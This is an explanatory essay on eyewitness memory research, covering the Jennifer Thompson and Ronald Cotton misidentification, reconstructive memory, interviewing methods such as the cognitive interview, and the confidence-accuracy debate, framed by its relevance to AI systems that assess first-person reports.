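# What eyewitness memory research implies for AI systems judging human reports

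## What happens between an event and a report of it?

Eyewitness memory research is the branch of psychology that measures how accurately people report events they saw or lived through. Hugo Münsterberg warned about witnesses' errors in *On the Witness Stand* in 1908, but the field took its modern form in the 1970s, when psychologists began showing volunteers films and slides of accidents and crimes and checking their answers against what the pictures contained. Most of this work was meant for police and courts. It also bears on AI systems, because people now tell them what they saw, did or felt, and some are built to assess what witnesses say. A first-person report is a person's statement about what they saw, did, experienced or feel. The best-known American example of a mistaken one is Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton.

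In the summer of 1984, a man broke into the home of Thompson, a 22-year-old student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. She studied his face during the attack so that she could identify him, as she later wrote in the New York Times article *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong* (2000). Some days later, the police showed her a set of photographs. She hesitated for nearly five minutes, then chose the photograph of a man named Cotton and said "I think this is the guy". Wixted and Wells, in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), class this as a low-confidence identification. The police then showed her a live lineup, in which Cotton was the only man whose photograph she had seen. She again took several minutes, and said he "looks the most like him", as Gronlund and Benjamin recount in *The new science of eyewitness memory* (2018).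 At the trial in 1985, she told the jury that she was "absolutely sure". The jury convicted Cotton, and he received a life sentence.

In prison Cotton met Bobby Poole, another convicted rapist, who looked so much like him that people often confused the two. Poole told a fellow inmate that he had attacked Thompson, according to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable or Is It* (2015). At a hearing before Cotton's second trial, in 1987, the court brought Poole in and Thompson got a good look at him. "I have never seen him in my life," she said. A DNA test in 1995 proved that Poole was the rapist. By then Cotton had spent more than ten years in prison.

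Thompson misremembered how sure she had been as well as whom she had seen. In her article, she described first seeing Cotton's photograph and wrote, "I was completely confident. I was sure," but she had not been. She was not defending the identification, since she wrote this five years after the DNA result, in an article about her own mistake.

### From seeing to saying

Five stages lie between an event and a report of it: perceiving the event, storing it, retrieving it, deciding what to say, and saying it to someone who has asked. An error can enter at any stage, and the report may sound the same whichever stage the error came from.

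What a witness perceives limits what they can later report accurately. Wixted and Wells list conditions that weaken a witness's memory of a culprit's face, including a short look, poor light, high stress, the sight of a weapon, and a culprit of a different race from the witness. Thompson had a long look and fully intended to remember the face, but she also had a knife at her throat, and she is white while Cotton is Black. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues report in *The history of an idea* (2025) that a meta-analysis of 27 eyewitness studies found that very high stress lowers accuracy. Many people assume instead that terror makes a scene easier to remember.

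After an event, a witness's memory of it fades and mixes with other information. Witnesses talk to each other, read the news, go over the event in their heads and answer questions about it. Psychologists use the term "contamination" when something encountered after the event changes a memory or the person's confidence in it. Time makes contamination worse because the original memory weakens and the person is less likely to notice that a new detail conflicts with it.

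The difference between memory and a recording is clearest at retrieval. People can recall some of what they have stored only with the right prompt. Gronlund and Benjamin give the example of a teacher who knows a student's name in class but cannot recall it when they meet in a restaurant. What does come back is incomplete, and the person uses expectations and general knowledge of how such events go to build an account around it. Psychologists therefore call memory reconstructive. This seems to be true even of people with "highly superior autobiographical memory", who can recall past days of their lives accurately and in great detail. In one experiment, they accepted false suggestions about an event as often as ordinary people did, which Loftus and colleagues take as a sign that they rebuild the past in the same way.

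Reconstruction would do less harm if each remembered detail came with a note of its origin. It does not, so the person has to work out whether a detail comes from the event, from a later conversation, from a photograph or from imagination. The name for this is source monitoring. A source-monitoring error occurs when the detail is a real memory of something, and the person assigns it to the wrong occasion. Faces are open to the same mistake. In a 2006 survey of 64 memory experts, cited in *Evaluating witness testimony*, 81% agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out as the culprit someone they have seen in another situation. (That is a measure of expert agreement, and it leaves open how often the mistake happens.)

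Thompson could have made this error when she saw Cotton for the second time, in the live lineup. By then his face was familiar from the photograph, whether or not he had raped her. She told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that his hair confused her in the lineup because it differed from the photograph, and that the photograph in turn differed from the man who attacked her. So she was comparing him with the photograph as well as with her memory of the rapist. The photograph may have gradually replaced the rapist's face in her memory. No one can prove this, but it would explain why she felt nothing when she looked at Poole in 1987.

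In the fourth stage, a witness who has retrieved something decides whether it is good enough to report. Gronlund and Benjamin describe this decision with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of choices made on uncertain evidence. The witness compares a face with memory and identifies the person if the match exceeds a threshold, called the decision criterion. Culprits match better than innocent people on average, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold can identify every culprit and reject every innocent person. The threshold also varies. A witness determined to see someone punished for the crime will accept a weak match, while one whom the police have warned against implicating an innocent person will require a strong one. Two witnesses with equally good memories can therefore give opposite answers.

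Witnesses also choose how much detail to give when they describe an event, and a listener hears only the version they choose. In an experiment by Weber and Brewer, summarised by Gronlund and Benjamin, people watched a video of a mock crime and answered each question about it twice, once precisely and once roughly. For example, they gave the length of the crime to the nearest 30 seconds and then as a two-minute range. The precise answers were right 44% of the time and the rough ones 72%. The participants then chose, question by question, which answer they would give to a police officer, and the chosen answers were right 64% of the time. This was much better than if they had always been precise, so they had some insight into what they knew, but they gave up some accuracy to be more informative.

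The last stage is elicitation, which covers everything done to obtain a report: the questions, the instructions, the feedback, the setting and the number of times the witness has already been asked. Elsewhere in her PBS interview, Thompson recalled that the police properly told her the man might or might not be among the photographs, but that after she chose one they said "We thought this might be the one". She also recalled that after the live lineup they told her she had picked the same man again. She felt "a huge amount of relief", because she expected a court to discredit a witness whose two choices differed. Such feedback inflates a witness's confidence and can also change the witness's memory of how confident they were at the start, which very probably explains what Thompson wrote in 2000.

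For years courts and journalists used the case as proof that eyewitnesses are unreliable. Gronlund and Benjamin draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that Thompson's slow and hesitant choice was a warning that she might be wrong, and that the legal system ignored it. Wixted and Wells agree, and think it is time to exonerate her too. *European exonerations*, a review of wrongful convictions in Europe, attributes a general version of the argument to Mickes and Wixted, who suspect that failing to preserve a witness's first response does more damage than the weakness of memory itself. The argument is good, but the case doesn't fit it perfectly. In Gronlund and Benjamin's own account, Thompson's first words were "Yeah. This is the one", and "I think this is the guy" came after. From her words alone, a detective could have thought she was fairly confident. The five minutes of silence before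 she spoke are harder to reconcile with confidence.

### Honest error and lying

Thompson never lied. When Poole and Cotton were both in the courtroom, she told PBS, the thought that she had the wrong man "never entered my head". Lie detection looks for signs that people don't believe what they are saying, so even a perfect lie detector would have passed her at both trials, and Cotton would still have gone to prison.

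Most mistaken identifications seem to be of this kind. Wixted and Wells count 349 American convictions that DNA testing had overturned since 1989, with a mistaken eyewitness in more than 70% of them, and write that no one doubts the good faith of the large majority of those witnesses. That is common opinion rather than a measurement, but the case histories support it. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, reviewed the first 250 DNA exonerations and found a misidentification in 190, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. In 57% of the trials with eyewitness testimony, he wrote in a passage that The American Prospect reprinted, the witnesses had earlier been unsure, or had picked someone else, or had picked nobody. Almost all of them were certain by the time of the trial, but their earlier hesitation suggests good faith, because people trying to frame a stranger would have little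 reason to hesitate at first.

Lying is also a major factor in wrongful convictions. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* separates mistaken witness identification from perjury and false accusation. According to the Registry's *2024 Annual Report*, 72% of that year's exonerations involved perjury or another false accusation, and 26% involved a mistaken identification. These figures cover all exonerations, including those without DNA evidence, and a single case can fall into both categories. Anyone assessing a report therefore has to judge both whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true, and evidence about the speaker's belief does little to settle whether the report is true.

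These percentages don't measure how often witnesses err, because every case in the collections ended in a wrongful conviction and the collections leave out all the witnesses who were right. To find that rate, researchers need events whose facts they know in advance.

### Lineups, base rates and credence

The lineup is the main tool for this. It shows the witness one suspect, in photographs or in person, among people the police know to be innocent, called fillers. Lineups in the United States usually have five fillers. They protect an innocent suspect because a witness who guesses will probably pick a filler, which reveals the guess. Every man in Thompson's photographs was a suspect, so the police would have had a case to pursue whichever one she picked.

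In laboratory studies, researchers stage the crime, so they know who did it. They show some witnesses a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit, and others a target-absent lineup, which has an innocent person in the culprit's place. Detectives do not know which kind they have put together. Both of Thompson's lineups were target-absent, so the right answer each time was "none of these".

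In 1978, Gary Wells divided the influences on a witness into estimator variables and system variables, terms the field still uses. Investigators cannot control estimator variables, such as the lighting, how long the witness looked or the presence of a knife, but they can control system variables, such as the choice of lineup fillers and the instructions to the witness. In practice, the influences at the perceiving stage are almost all estimator variables, and those at the asking stage are almost all system variables. Wixted and Wells call a first test of a witness's memory "pristine" when investigators have handled the system variables well and nothing has yet contaminated the memory.

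The probability that a report is true also depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing in question is true before anyone hears the report. For lineups, it is the share that contain the culprit. Gronlund and Benjamin cite an estimate of only 35% for the police department in Houston, Texas. The estimate comes from fitting a statistical model to witnesses' choices, and they say more work is needed to confirm it. In an invented example, witnesses pick the suspect in 60% of lineups that contain the culprit and in 6% of those that don't. With a base rate of 35%, 100 lineups yield 21 identifications of culprits and about 4 of innocent suspects, so 84% of the identified suspects are guilty. If the police build their lineups more carefully and the base rate is 80%, the share rises to 98%, even though the witnesses are no better.

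That share is a natural guide to credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.84 in an identification thinks it is 84% likely to be correct. Such credences are well calibrated if about 84 of every 100 identifications given that credence are correct.

How much credence an AI system should give a first-person report may depend on how the report was elicited. Suppose a tool reads witness statements and scores how likely each is to be accurate. Thompson's 1985 testimony would give it a fluent, sincere and certain account, while a recording of her first session with the photographs would give it five minutes of hesitation and an "I think". The witness and the accused are the same in both, but a tool that receives only the testimony cannot recover the earlier hesitation from it.

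Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her manager promised her a promotion at a meeting last spring, and she wants help with a complaint. She is very likely sincere, but the chatbot has no recording of the meeting and no second witness, and it does not know how often she has told the story or to whom. Its own questions could also influence her account. If it asks "What exactly did he promise you?", it presupposes that he made a promise, which could affect how she next describes the meeting.

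## How accurate are accounts in a witness's own words, and what does questioning change?

To check accounts that people give in their own words, researchers either stage an event or look for one that a camera caught.

Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested people's memory of two events for which the researchers knew what had happened. One was a mask fitting that a hospital required of all its employees. The other was an audio-guided art tour that the researchers had designed, as Diamond explains in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory*. Younger and older adults, 74 in all according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*, described what had happened in as much detail as they could, between two days and two years later. The researchers split each account into single details, such as an action or a colour, and checked every one they could.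 Between 93% and 95% of the checked details were right, regardless of the person's age or the length of the delay.

However, people left out most of what had happened, recalling at most about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Their accuracy, the share of stated details that are right, was high and stable, while their completeness, the share of the event that they reported, was low and fell with time. Memory for the order of events is also weak. In a related study, older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the true sequence, according to Baycrest, a hospital and research centre in Toronto.

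The memory scientists whom Diamond and his colleagues surveyed had expected much lower accuracy. They may have been thinking of experiments in which someone tries to mislead the participants, which nobody did here. Diamond limits the finding to fairly "clean" conditions, without misinformation, leading questions or other events that are easy to confuse with the one being recalled. The participants were also recalling a calm event, an art tour.

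Accounts of crimes can be about as accurate as accounts of calmer events. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher (2018), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, describe three studies that compared what witnesses told the police with security camera footage. Woolnough and MacLeod studied eight assaults, each with a victim and a bystander, and found that 96% of the details were right for both groups. Most of these details were actions, such as someone knocking the victim to the ground. In a study of armed robberies in Oslo, 87% of the checkable details in descriptions of the robbers were right. In the third study, of 29 witnesses to the murder of Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, only 58% of the attributes they reported were right. Those witnesses had waited together and discussed the attack before the police interviewed them, and the researchers thought this was the most likely reason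 for the low figure. That explanation is plausible, but the Lindh and Oslo cases also differ in other ways, so the gap of 29 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of the discussion.

### Withholding answers and giving vaguer ones

People can stay accurate as their memory fades because they choose what to say. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, give the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. Her completeness (they call it quantity) is 60%, and her accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who was not there, her completeness stays at 60% but her accuracy drops to 75%.

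In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person who is asked a question thinks of a best answer and then judges how likely it is to be right, a step called monitoring. They give the answer if that probability passes a threshold and otherwise withhold it. The threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is therefore one half when *k* is 1, and 0.9 when *k* is 9. People adjust in this direction. When Koriat and Goldsmith told participants that a single wrong answer would forfeit all their winnings, a quarter of them made no errors, though as a group they also gave fewer right answers.

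An invented example shows the effect on a witness statement. An interviewer has ten questions about a robbery, and the witness has some answer in mind for each. She is certain of five answers, and all five are right. She is fairly sure that the robber was 5 feet 11, which is right, and that the car was navy blue, when it was actually black. Her other three answers are guesses, and one of them is right.

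| What she reports | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, because she must | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Everything except the guesses | 7 | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| Only what she is certain of | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| The certain five, plus "about six feet" and "a dark car" | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70%, two of them vague |

When a witness has to answer all ten questions, the share of her answers that are correct (accuracy) equals the share of the questions she answers correctly (completeness), because both are out of ten. Forcing her to answer also hides her doubts. If three of her answers are guesses, the listener can't tell which ones.

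In experiments, accuracy can rise more than it does in the example. *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014) reviews two experiments with general-knowledge questions in which the freedom to skip raised accuracy from 47% to 76% and from 28% to 75%. Completeness fell by only 9 and 6 percentage points. These gains depend on people being able to tell which of their answers are likely to be right. Some questions tend to produce confident wrong answers, such as who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" (it was Schubert). On a set of these, the freedom to skip raised accuracy only from 12% to 21%. The participants relied on their confidence as usual, but it was a poor guide to which answers were right. If the certainty of the witness in the table were unrelated to whether she was right, dropping three answers would on average leave her accuracy at 70% and cut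 her completeness to 49%.

Making an answer vaguer works in a similar way. Goldsmith and his co-authors propose that people give the most precise answer that still feels safe enough, which fits Weber and Brewer's experiment, in which participants chose between exact and rough answers. But when people know very little, a safe answer may be too vague to be useful, such as "between five and seven feet tall" for an attacker's height. They then often prefer a precise answer that they doubt, unless "don't know" is available. They can also give the precise answer and mark it as doubtful. In a study by Paulo, Albuquerque and Bull that Wixted and colleagues describe, statements with a spontaneous "I think" or "maybe" were right 65% of the time, and unqualified statements 90%. A summary that changes "I think it was a red shirt" to "the shirt was red" removes this information about how likely the statement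 is to be right.

Leaving out some details and giving others only roughly probably explains much of the stable accuracy over two years in the study by Diamond, Armson and Levine. In one experiment that Goldsmith and colleagues review, the number of correct statements about an event fell steeply over four weeks, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. In another, people gave rough answers more often after a day than immediately, and their accuracy held. After a week they gave rough answers even more often, but accuracy fell, partly because the experiment did not let them say "don't know".

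### From open questions to leading ones

Interviewers can start with an open invitation, such as "Tell me everything you saw". A specific question ("What colour was the car?") sets the topic but leaves the answer to the witness. A closed question ("Was it blue?") also supplies a possible answer, and a leading question ("It was blue, wasn't it?") implies that this answer is correct. Less of the account comes from the witness as the interviewer moves from open to leading questions.

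In a study described in the review by Goldsmith and colleagues, Evans and Fisher compared free narratives, specific questions and yes-no questions. Participants watched a video of a mock crime and gave their accounts either ten minutes or a week later. Accuracy was 94% for free narratives and 84% for both kinds of question, and it was only about 3 points lower after a week than after ten minutes. Participants could say "don't know". When the experimenters also made them answer the questions they had declined, accuracy fell from 91% to 79%, according to Wixted and colleagues.

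Closed questions get much of their poor reputation from studies that force people to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith found that a multiple-choice test was as accurate as free recall once people could skip items. However, they used laboratory material, and in Evans and Fisher's experiment free narratives were still 10 points more accurate even though nobody had to answer. This is probably because people telling a story also choose the topics, and so leave out the ones they remember badly. If so, the 94% accuracy applies to the details people volunteer, and an interviewer who then asks about the rest should expect lower accuracy.

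Witnesses rarely answer "don't know" unless they are told they can. Weber and Perfect showed people a single suspect and asked whether he was the culprit. When the experimenters didn't mention the option, 98% answered yes or no. When they offered it explicitly, false identifications fell by almost half, with no drop in correct ones. The reply is ambiguous, though. It can mean "I have forgotten", "I never saw that" or "that didn't happen", and a follow-up question can often establish which.

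Leading questions affect children more than adults. Roebers and Fernandez showed a short video to adults and to children aged six to eight, then asked about things that were not in it, so that "don't know" was the right reply. Both groups gave that reply to neutral questions 64% of the time. When the questions took the form "The girl held a bouquet of flowers in her hand, didn't she?", adults gave it 57% of the time and children 30%. The children did better on misleading questions when they had a reward for accuracy, so they erred partly because they thought they had to agree.

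Young children say less unprompted, which tempts interviewers to ask closed questions. In *Recall Accuracy in Children*, seven-year-olds gave an average of 31 accurate answers in free recall, while adults gave 78. On questions that offered a choice of answers, the two groups gave almost the same number of right answers (7.6 and 7.7), but the children gave more wrong ones (3.2 against 2.4). Closed questions therefore get information from a quiet child, but about three in ten of the children's answers to them were wrong. Questions can also plant wrong details in memory, which is part of the misinformation effect.

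### The cognitive interview

A better way to get more from a witness is the cognitive interview, which Geiselman and colleagues developed in 1984. Paulo, Albuquerque and colleagues (2015) list its four original techniques. The interviewer asks the witness to mentally return to the scene, including the surroundings and how they felt, because such cues help retrieval. The witness then reports everything, however trivial, since witnesses otherwise hold back details they wrongly think are irrelevant. Next, the witness recounts the events in a different order, such as backwards, which makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens. Finally, the witness describes the scene from another position, such as that of someone else who was there.

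Later versions also change how the interviewer behaves. The witness does most of the talking and begins with an uninterrupted narrative. The interviewer explains how much detail is useful and that "don't know" is a good answer. The interviewer also fits follow-up questions to what the witness has just described.

A meta-analysis by Köhnken and colleagues, which Wixted and colleagues cite, covered 42 studies and nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with other interviews, the cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and incorrect details by 0.28. This means the average person in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about four in five people in an ordinary one, and more incorrect details than about three in five. Of the details people reported, 85% were correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in the others. Accuracy can rise even when errors increase,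 as long as correct details increase proportionally more. For example, if a witness would give 41 correct details and 9 incorrect ones in an ordinary interview, but 57 correct and 10 incorrect in a cognitive interview, accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%.

Telling witnesses to "report everything" invites them to lower their threshold for reporting a detail, and Horry and colleagues (2020) interpret the rise in both kinds of detail as a sign that they do. But a lower threshold alone should reduce accuracy, because the extra details are the ones witnesses trusted least. Accuracy did not fall, so the interview probably also helps people remember more.

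Professional interviewers get similar results. At a training centre for American federal investigators, staff interviewed people about a meeting they had attended 3 to 43 days earlier and checked the answers against the centre's records. The cognitive interview produced more information than a standard one, with almost the same accuracy (88% against 87%). In a field test in the robbery division of the Metro-Dade police in Florida, seven detectives trained in the method got considerably more information from real witnesses than nine untrained colleagues did. Other evidence supported more than 93% of the details in both groups, but that evidence came mainly from other witnesses, who can make the same mistake.

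According to Wixted and his co-authors, police officers seldom ask cooperative witnesses blatantly suggestive questions. Officers miss information mostly because they don't ask for it well, so the method can improve completeness more than accuracy.

### Interviews with children, and accounts taken early

The best-known structured method for interviewing children is the protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer first tells the child that they may say "I don't know" and should correct the interviewer's mistakes. The child then practises by describing a neutral event at length. The interviewer next turns to the suspected abuse, starting with an open invitation and following with prompts that pick up the child's own words ("You said he came in. Tell me more about that"). Closed questions come last, for essential facts that are still missing.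 In terms of Koriat and Goldsmith's model, the protocol helps children control their answers, which they often don't realise they can do.

Abused children often report that the abuse happened many times, so the measured accuracy of their accounts depends on whether details from other occasions count as errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Differences in Children's Reports of Single and Repeated Events* (Woiwod, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2019) combined 31 experiments with 3,099 children. Children who had been through an event repeatedly were less accurate than children who had been through it once when only details from the occasion in question counted as correct. Woiwod and her co-authors argue that this definition is too narrow. A child who moves a real detail from one swimming lesson to another has made a source-monitoring error, but has not invented anything. Such an error matters when a court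 needs the date of one particular assault, but may not matter when it needs to know whether assaults took place.

Police officers can't interview every witness at once, so psychologists adapted the cognitive interview into the Self-Administered Interview, a form that witnesses can fill in on their own soon after the event. As in the spoken version, people typically report more correct details and more incorrect ones, according to Horry and colleagues. Giving an early account also helps people report more later. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, people who had first given an account to a chatbot later reported 51% of the 111 items of event information, compared with 47% for people who had first given one to a person and 34% for people who had given none. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors in the free-recall part of that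 later interview.

### Telling it again

That result is good news about repetition, but it concerns people who told their story without anyone pushing them towards particular answers. Repeated suggestion makes accounts less accurate. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, write that false memories become richer, more compelling and more likely with each interview. The number of earlier interviews therefore reveals little without some knowledge of what the interviewers asked. Pressing a witness who has said "don't know" can also be pointless. In a lineup experiment by Perfect and Weber, the guesses people made after that reply added no useful information.

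Honest accounts change a good deal between tellings, although many listeners judge whether an account is true by whether it stays the same. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, 30 people each went through 30 events in virtual reality. They were tested immediately, after a week and after a month, and freely recalled about 16 events on average each time. But only 339 of the 900 events, or about 11 per person, were recalled on every test. So about five of the events that a typical person recalled on one test were missing from at least one other, although all of them had happened. The missing events were often still in memory, since people recognised 88% of the events after a month. A detail that first appears in a second interview may therefore be a real memory that the person did not recall in the first.

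Contradictions are more serious than omissions. If a witness says on Monday that the car was blue and on Friday that it was black, at least one answer is wrong. The contradiction is a reason to doubt what she says about the car, but a much weaker reason to doubt the rest of her account.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A false memory that has gained detail over several interviews can be stable, and Thompson identified the same innocent man at two trials. Agreement between witnesses is also a poor guarantee if they have talked to each other, as the witnesses to the Lindh murder had. Repeated accounts are most useful as evidence when they are independent, but two statements from one person rarely are, because the person is partly remembering the first statement when giving the second.

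### The dispute over calling memory reliable

Wixted and colleagues conclude from the evidence on recall and lineups that eyewitness memory is reliable if it is uncontaminated and investigators test it properly. They compare it with DNA testing, which is considered reliable even though laboratories sometimes contaminate samples and a degraded sample may match one person in four, because each result comes with a measure of its strength. They argue that a witness's confidence at the first test likewise shows how strong the identification is. By this definition, a witness who says "I'm not sure, maybe him" and picks the wrong man has given reliable evidence, because the stated doubt marks the identification as weak.

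Wade, Nash and Lindsay (2018), in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, use "reliable" in its ordinary sense of dependable, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means. They accept most of the evidence, but object that the old verdict and the new one could both be true if uncontaminated first tests are rare. Witnesses often talk to each other before the police arrive, and victims of sexual assault probably often talk to friends, family or medical staff first. Nobody knows how often the first recorded account is the first telling. Wade, Nash and Lindsay also ask how reliable is reliable enough, since about 10% of what witnesses to a supermarket robbery reported with "absolute certainty" was wrong. Wixted and his co-authors average the same study's data differently and get 15%. Berkowitz and Frenda (2018), in *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, also question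 how police collect statements of confidence and how often real cases meet the conditions.

Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *In the DNA Exoneration Cases, Eyewitness Memory was Not the Problem*, reply that they never claimed such conditions were normal. They argue that poor conditions do not prove a first report wrong, and that their critics have no direct evidence that first reports in real investigations are unreliable. In their view, even the Lindh study does not show whether the witnesses gave their wrong details with confidence. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses all witnesses, but it is less help to a listener who has only one account and does not know its history, because that listener cannot tell whether the conditions for trusting confidence hold.

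*Regaining Consensus on the Reliability of Memory* (Brewin, Andrews and Mickes, 2020) widened the argument from witnesses to memory in general, which it called "malleable, but essentially reliable". It disputed the common claims that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, that researchers can easily implant false childhood memories, and that the public thinks memory works like a video camera. The sharpest replies concern implantation. In these studies, researchers tell people about a childhood event that never happened, mixed in with real ones. Brewin and Andrews had earlier found full false memories in only 15% of participants. *What science tells us about false and repressed memories* (Otgaar, Howe and Patihis, 2022) objects that this average mixes studies with different scoring methods. Re-scoring eight studies with one method gave 30.4%. A further 23% accepted that the event had happened,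 and *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2021) describes the two groups together as "surely not a small minority".

The higher figure has better support, because it applies one standard to every transcript. It does not contradict the 93% to 95% accuracy that Diamond, Armson and Levine found, because implantation studies measure how many people give way to deliberate suggestion, while the art tour study measured how accurate people are when nobody suggests anything. Brewin and his colleagues also make an exception for contamination and prolonged suggestion, so the two camps disagree more about which situation is typical than about the data.

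Conway and Howe (2022), in *On the Nature of Human Memory*, reject the idea that memory is "basically accurate". They argue that memories are mental representations to which "simple binary notions of 'true' or 'false' do not apply". This is hard to accept for much of what witnesses report. A report that a shirt was red is either true or false, and security footage can show which. Their objection is stronger for reports of what an experience meant or how it felt, which footage can't check.

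## Does a witness's confidence show whether the witness is right?

Much of the argument for trusting eyewitness memory depends on confidence. If witnesses who feel sure are usually right, and those who feel unsure are often wrong, a listener can sort good reports from bad ones without knowing what happened. For decades most psychologists thought confidence was nearly useless for this, and American courts followed them. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia advised trial judges to stop telling jurors they could consider a witness's certainty, because of a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" with accuracy. New Jersey adopted similar jury instructions in 2012.

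Expert opinion has since changed. The psychologist Travis Seale-Carlisle and his colleagues surveyed memory researchers for *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024). According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, 90% agreed that confidence can be informative about accuracy if the police follow best practice and ask for it immediately after the witness decides. Experts in a similar survey in 2001 had been sceptical. The main change since then is in how researchers analyse the experiments, which are much the same as before.

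### Three measures of the same choices

The first researchers scored each witness 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then correlated these scores with confidence. The correlation coefficient ranges from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Studies in the late 1970s mostly found values between 0 and .20, but they combined witnesses who had picked someone with witnesses who had rejected the lineup. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments, separated the two groups, and found a correlation of .41 among those who had picked someone, which psychologists usually class as between a medium and a large effect. Wixted and Wells show that later authors nevertheless kept citing the 1995 paper as proof that the relation was weak.

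A correlation also doesn't measure what a juror wants to know, which is how likely a witness with a given level of confidence is to be right. In 1996 Juslin, Olsson and Winman showed that the correlation can be low even when confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that people who are 60% sure, for example, are right 60% of the time. The correlation depends on how many witnesses use each level of confidence. If nearly everyone is about 60% sure, confidence varies too little to explain much of the variation in accuracy.

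Researchers therefore turned to the calibration curve, which plots the percentage of right choices at each level of confidence. Brewer and Wells (2006) tested people's memory of the thief and the waiter in a video of a staged crime. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter. However, witnesses who were 90–100% confident in their choice were right 84.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for those who were 0–20% confident. The most confident witnesses still seem overconfident.

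Much of this apparent overconfidence comes from fillers. A calibration curve counts the choice of a filler as an error, which is fair to the question of how well witnesses know their own memory. But the police will not charge a filler. A court needs to know how often witnesses who picked the *suspect* were right, so the third measure, suspect-identification accuracy, leaves filler choices out. For each level of confidence it is:

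**correct suspect identifications ÷ (correct suspect identifications + identifications of innocent suspects)**

Many laboratory lineups without the culprit have no designated innocent suspect, so researchers estimate how often one would be chosen by dividing the total number of wrong choices by the number of faces. In a fair six-person lineup, an innocent suspect should attract about a sixth of the wrong choices.

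The three measures can differ on the same data. For example, in an invented experiment, 744 witnesses each picked someone from a six-person lineup. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the wrong choices come from lineups without the culprit.

| Confidence | Picked the culprit | Picked an innocent person | Innocent suspects among them | Calibration: right choices | Suspect-identification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
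| Low | 24 | 96 | 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Medium | 252 | 252 | 42 | 50% | 86% |
| High | 102 | 18 | 3 | 85% | 97% |

The correlation between confidence and accuracy in this table is a modest .37, because two thirds of the witnesses chose "medium" and only half of those witnesses were right. The correlation describes the whole group, while the last column describes the witness a juror is listening to. The correlation also includes all 18 wrong choices made with high confidence, although only three of them would have put a suspect in danger.

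Real data show the same pattern. Wixted and Wells asked for the original records of the 30 experiments from the 1995 review but could get only three. The average correlation in those three was .37, so confidence accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Yet suspect-identification accuracy averaged 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence and 97.0% at the highest. The 61.4% figure is slightly inflated because one experiment included the culprit in about two thirds of its lineups instead of half.

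Wixted and Wells then pooled 15 later studies that had used fair lineups, adult witnesses, and a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Suspect identifications made with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time on average, with a range across studies from 37.5% to 83.3%. That average is only a little better than chance, since witnesses who picked faces at random would land on guilty and innocent suspects equally often and be right 50% of the time. Identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, with a narrower range of 94.2% to 99.7%.

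The 97% figure is an average for good conditions, and it depends on the assumption that witnesses choose an innocent suspect no more often than a filler. In an experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, highly confident identifications were only about 86% accurate even though the lineups were fair, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the lower accuracy. Confidence is also a poorer guide to accuracy when the witness is about 13 or younger, or rates their confidence some time after making the choice.

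### Why confidence follows accuracy

Signal detection theory predicts that confidence and accuracy should rise together. Suppose that above the threshold for identifying anyone, the witness has further thresholds for medium and high confidence. The higher the threshold, the fewer innocent people pass it relative to culprits, because culprits usually match better. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with a simple version of the model, in which the witness judges one face at a time:

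| Confidence | Culprits identified | Innocent people identified | Accuracy if half the faces are culprits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 9% | 59% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 76% |
| High | 37% | 2% | 95% |

A witness's confidence can indicate accuracy even if the witness has no special insight into memory. The witness only has to notice how strong the match feels and have learned from everyday life that strong matches are usually right. Confidence stops being a reliable guide when a face feels familiar for some reason other than the crime, such as an earlier photograph, or when an officer's remark gives the witness another reason to feel sure.

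If witnesses kept the same confidence thresholds when a poor view left them with a weaker memory, the confident ones would make more mistakes. Semmler and colleagues proposed in 2018 that witnesses instead adjust their thresholds, so that a person who knows the light was bad or the culprit was far away demands a stronger match before claiming to be sure. This is called a likelihood ratio theory because the witness behaves as if estimating how much more probable a given match is for a culprit than for an innocent person.

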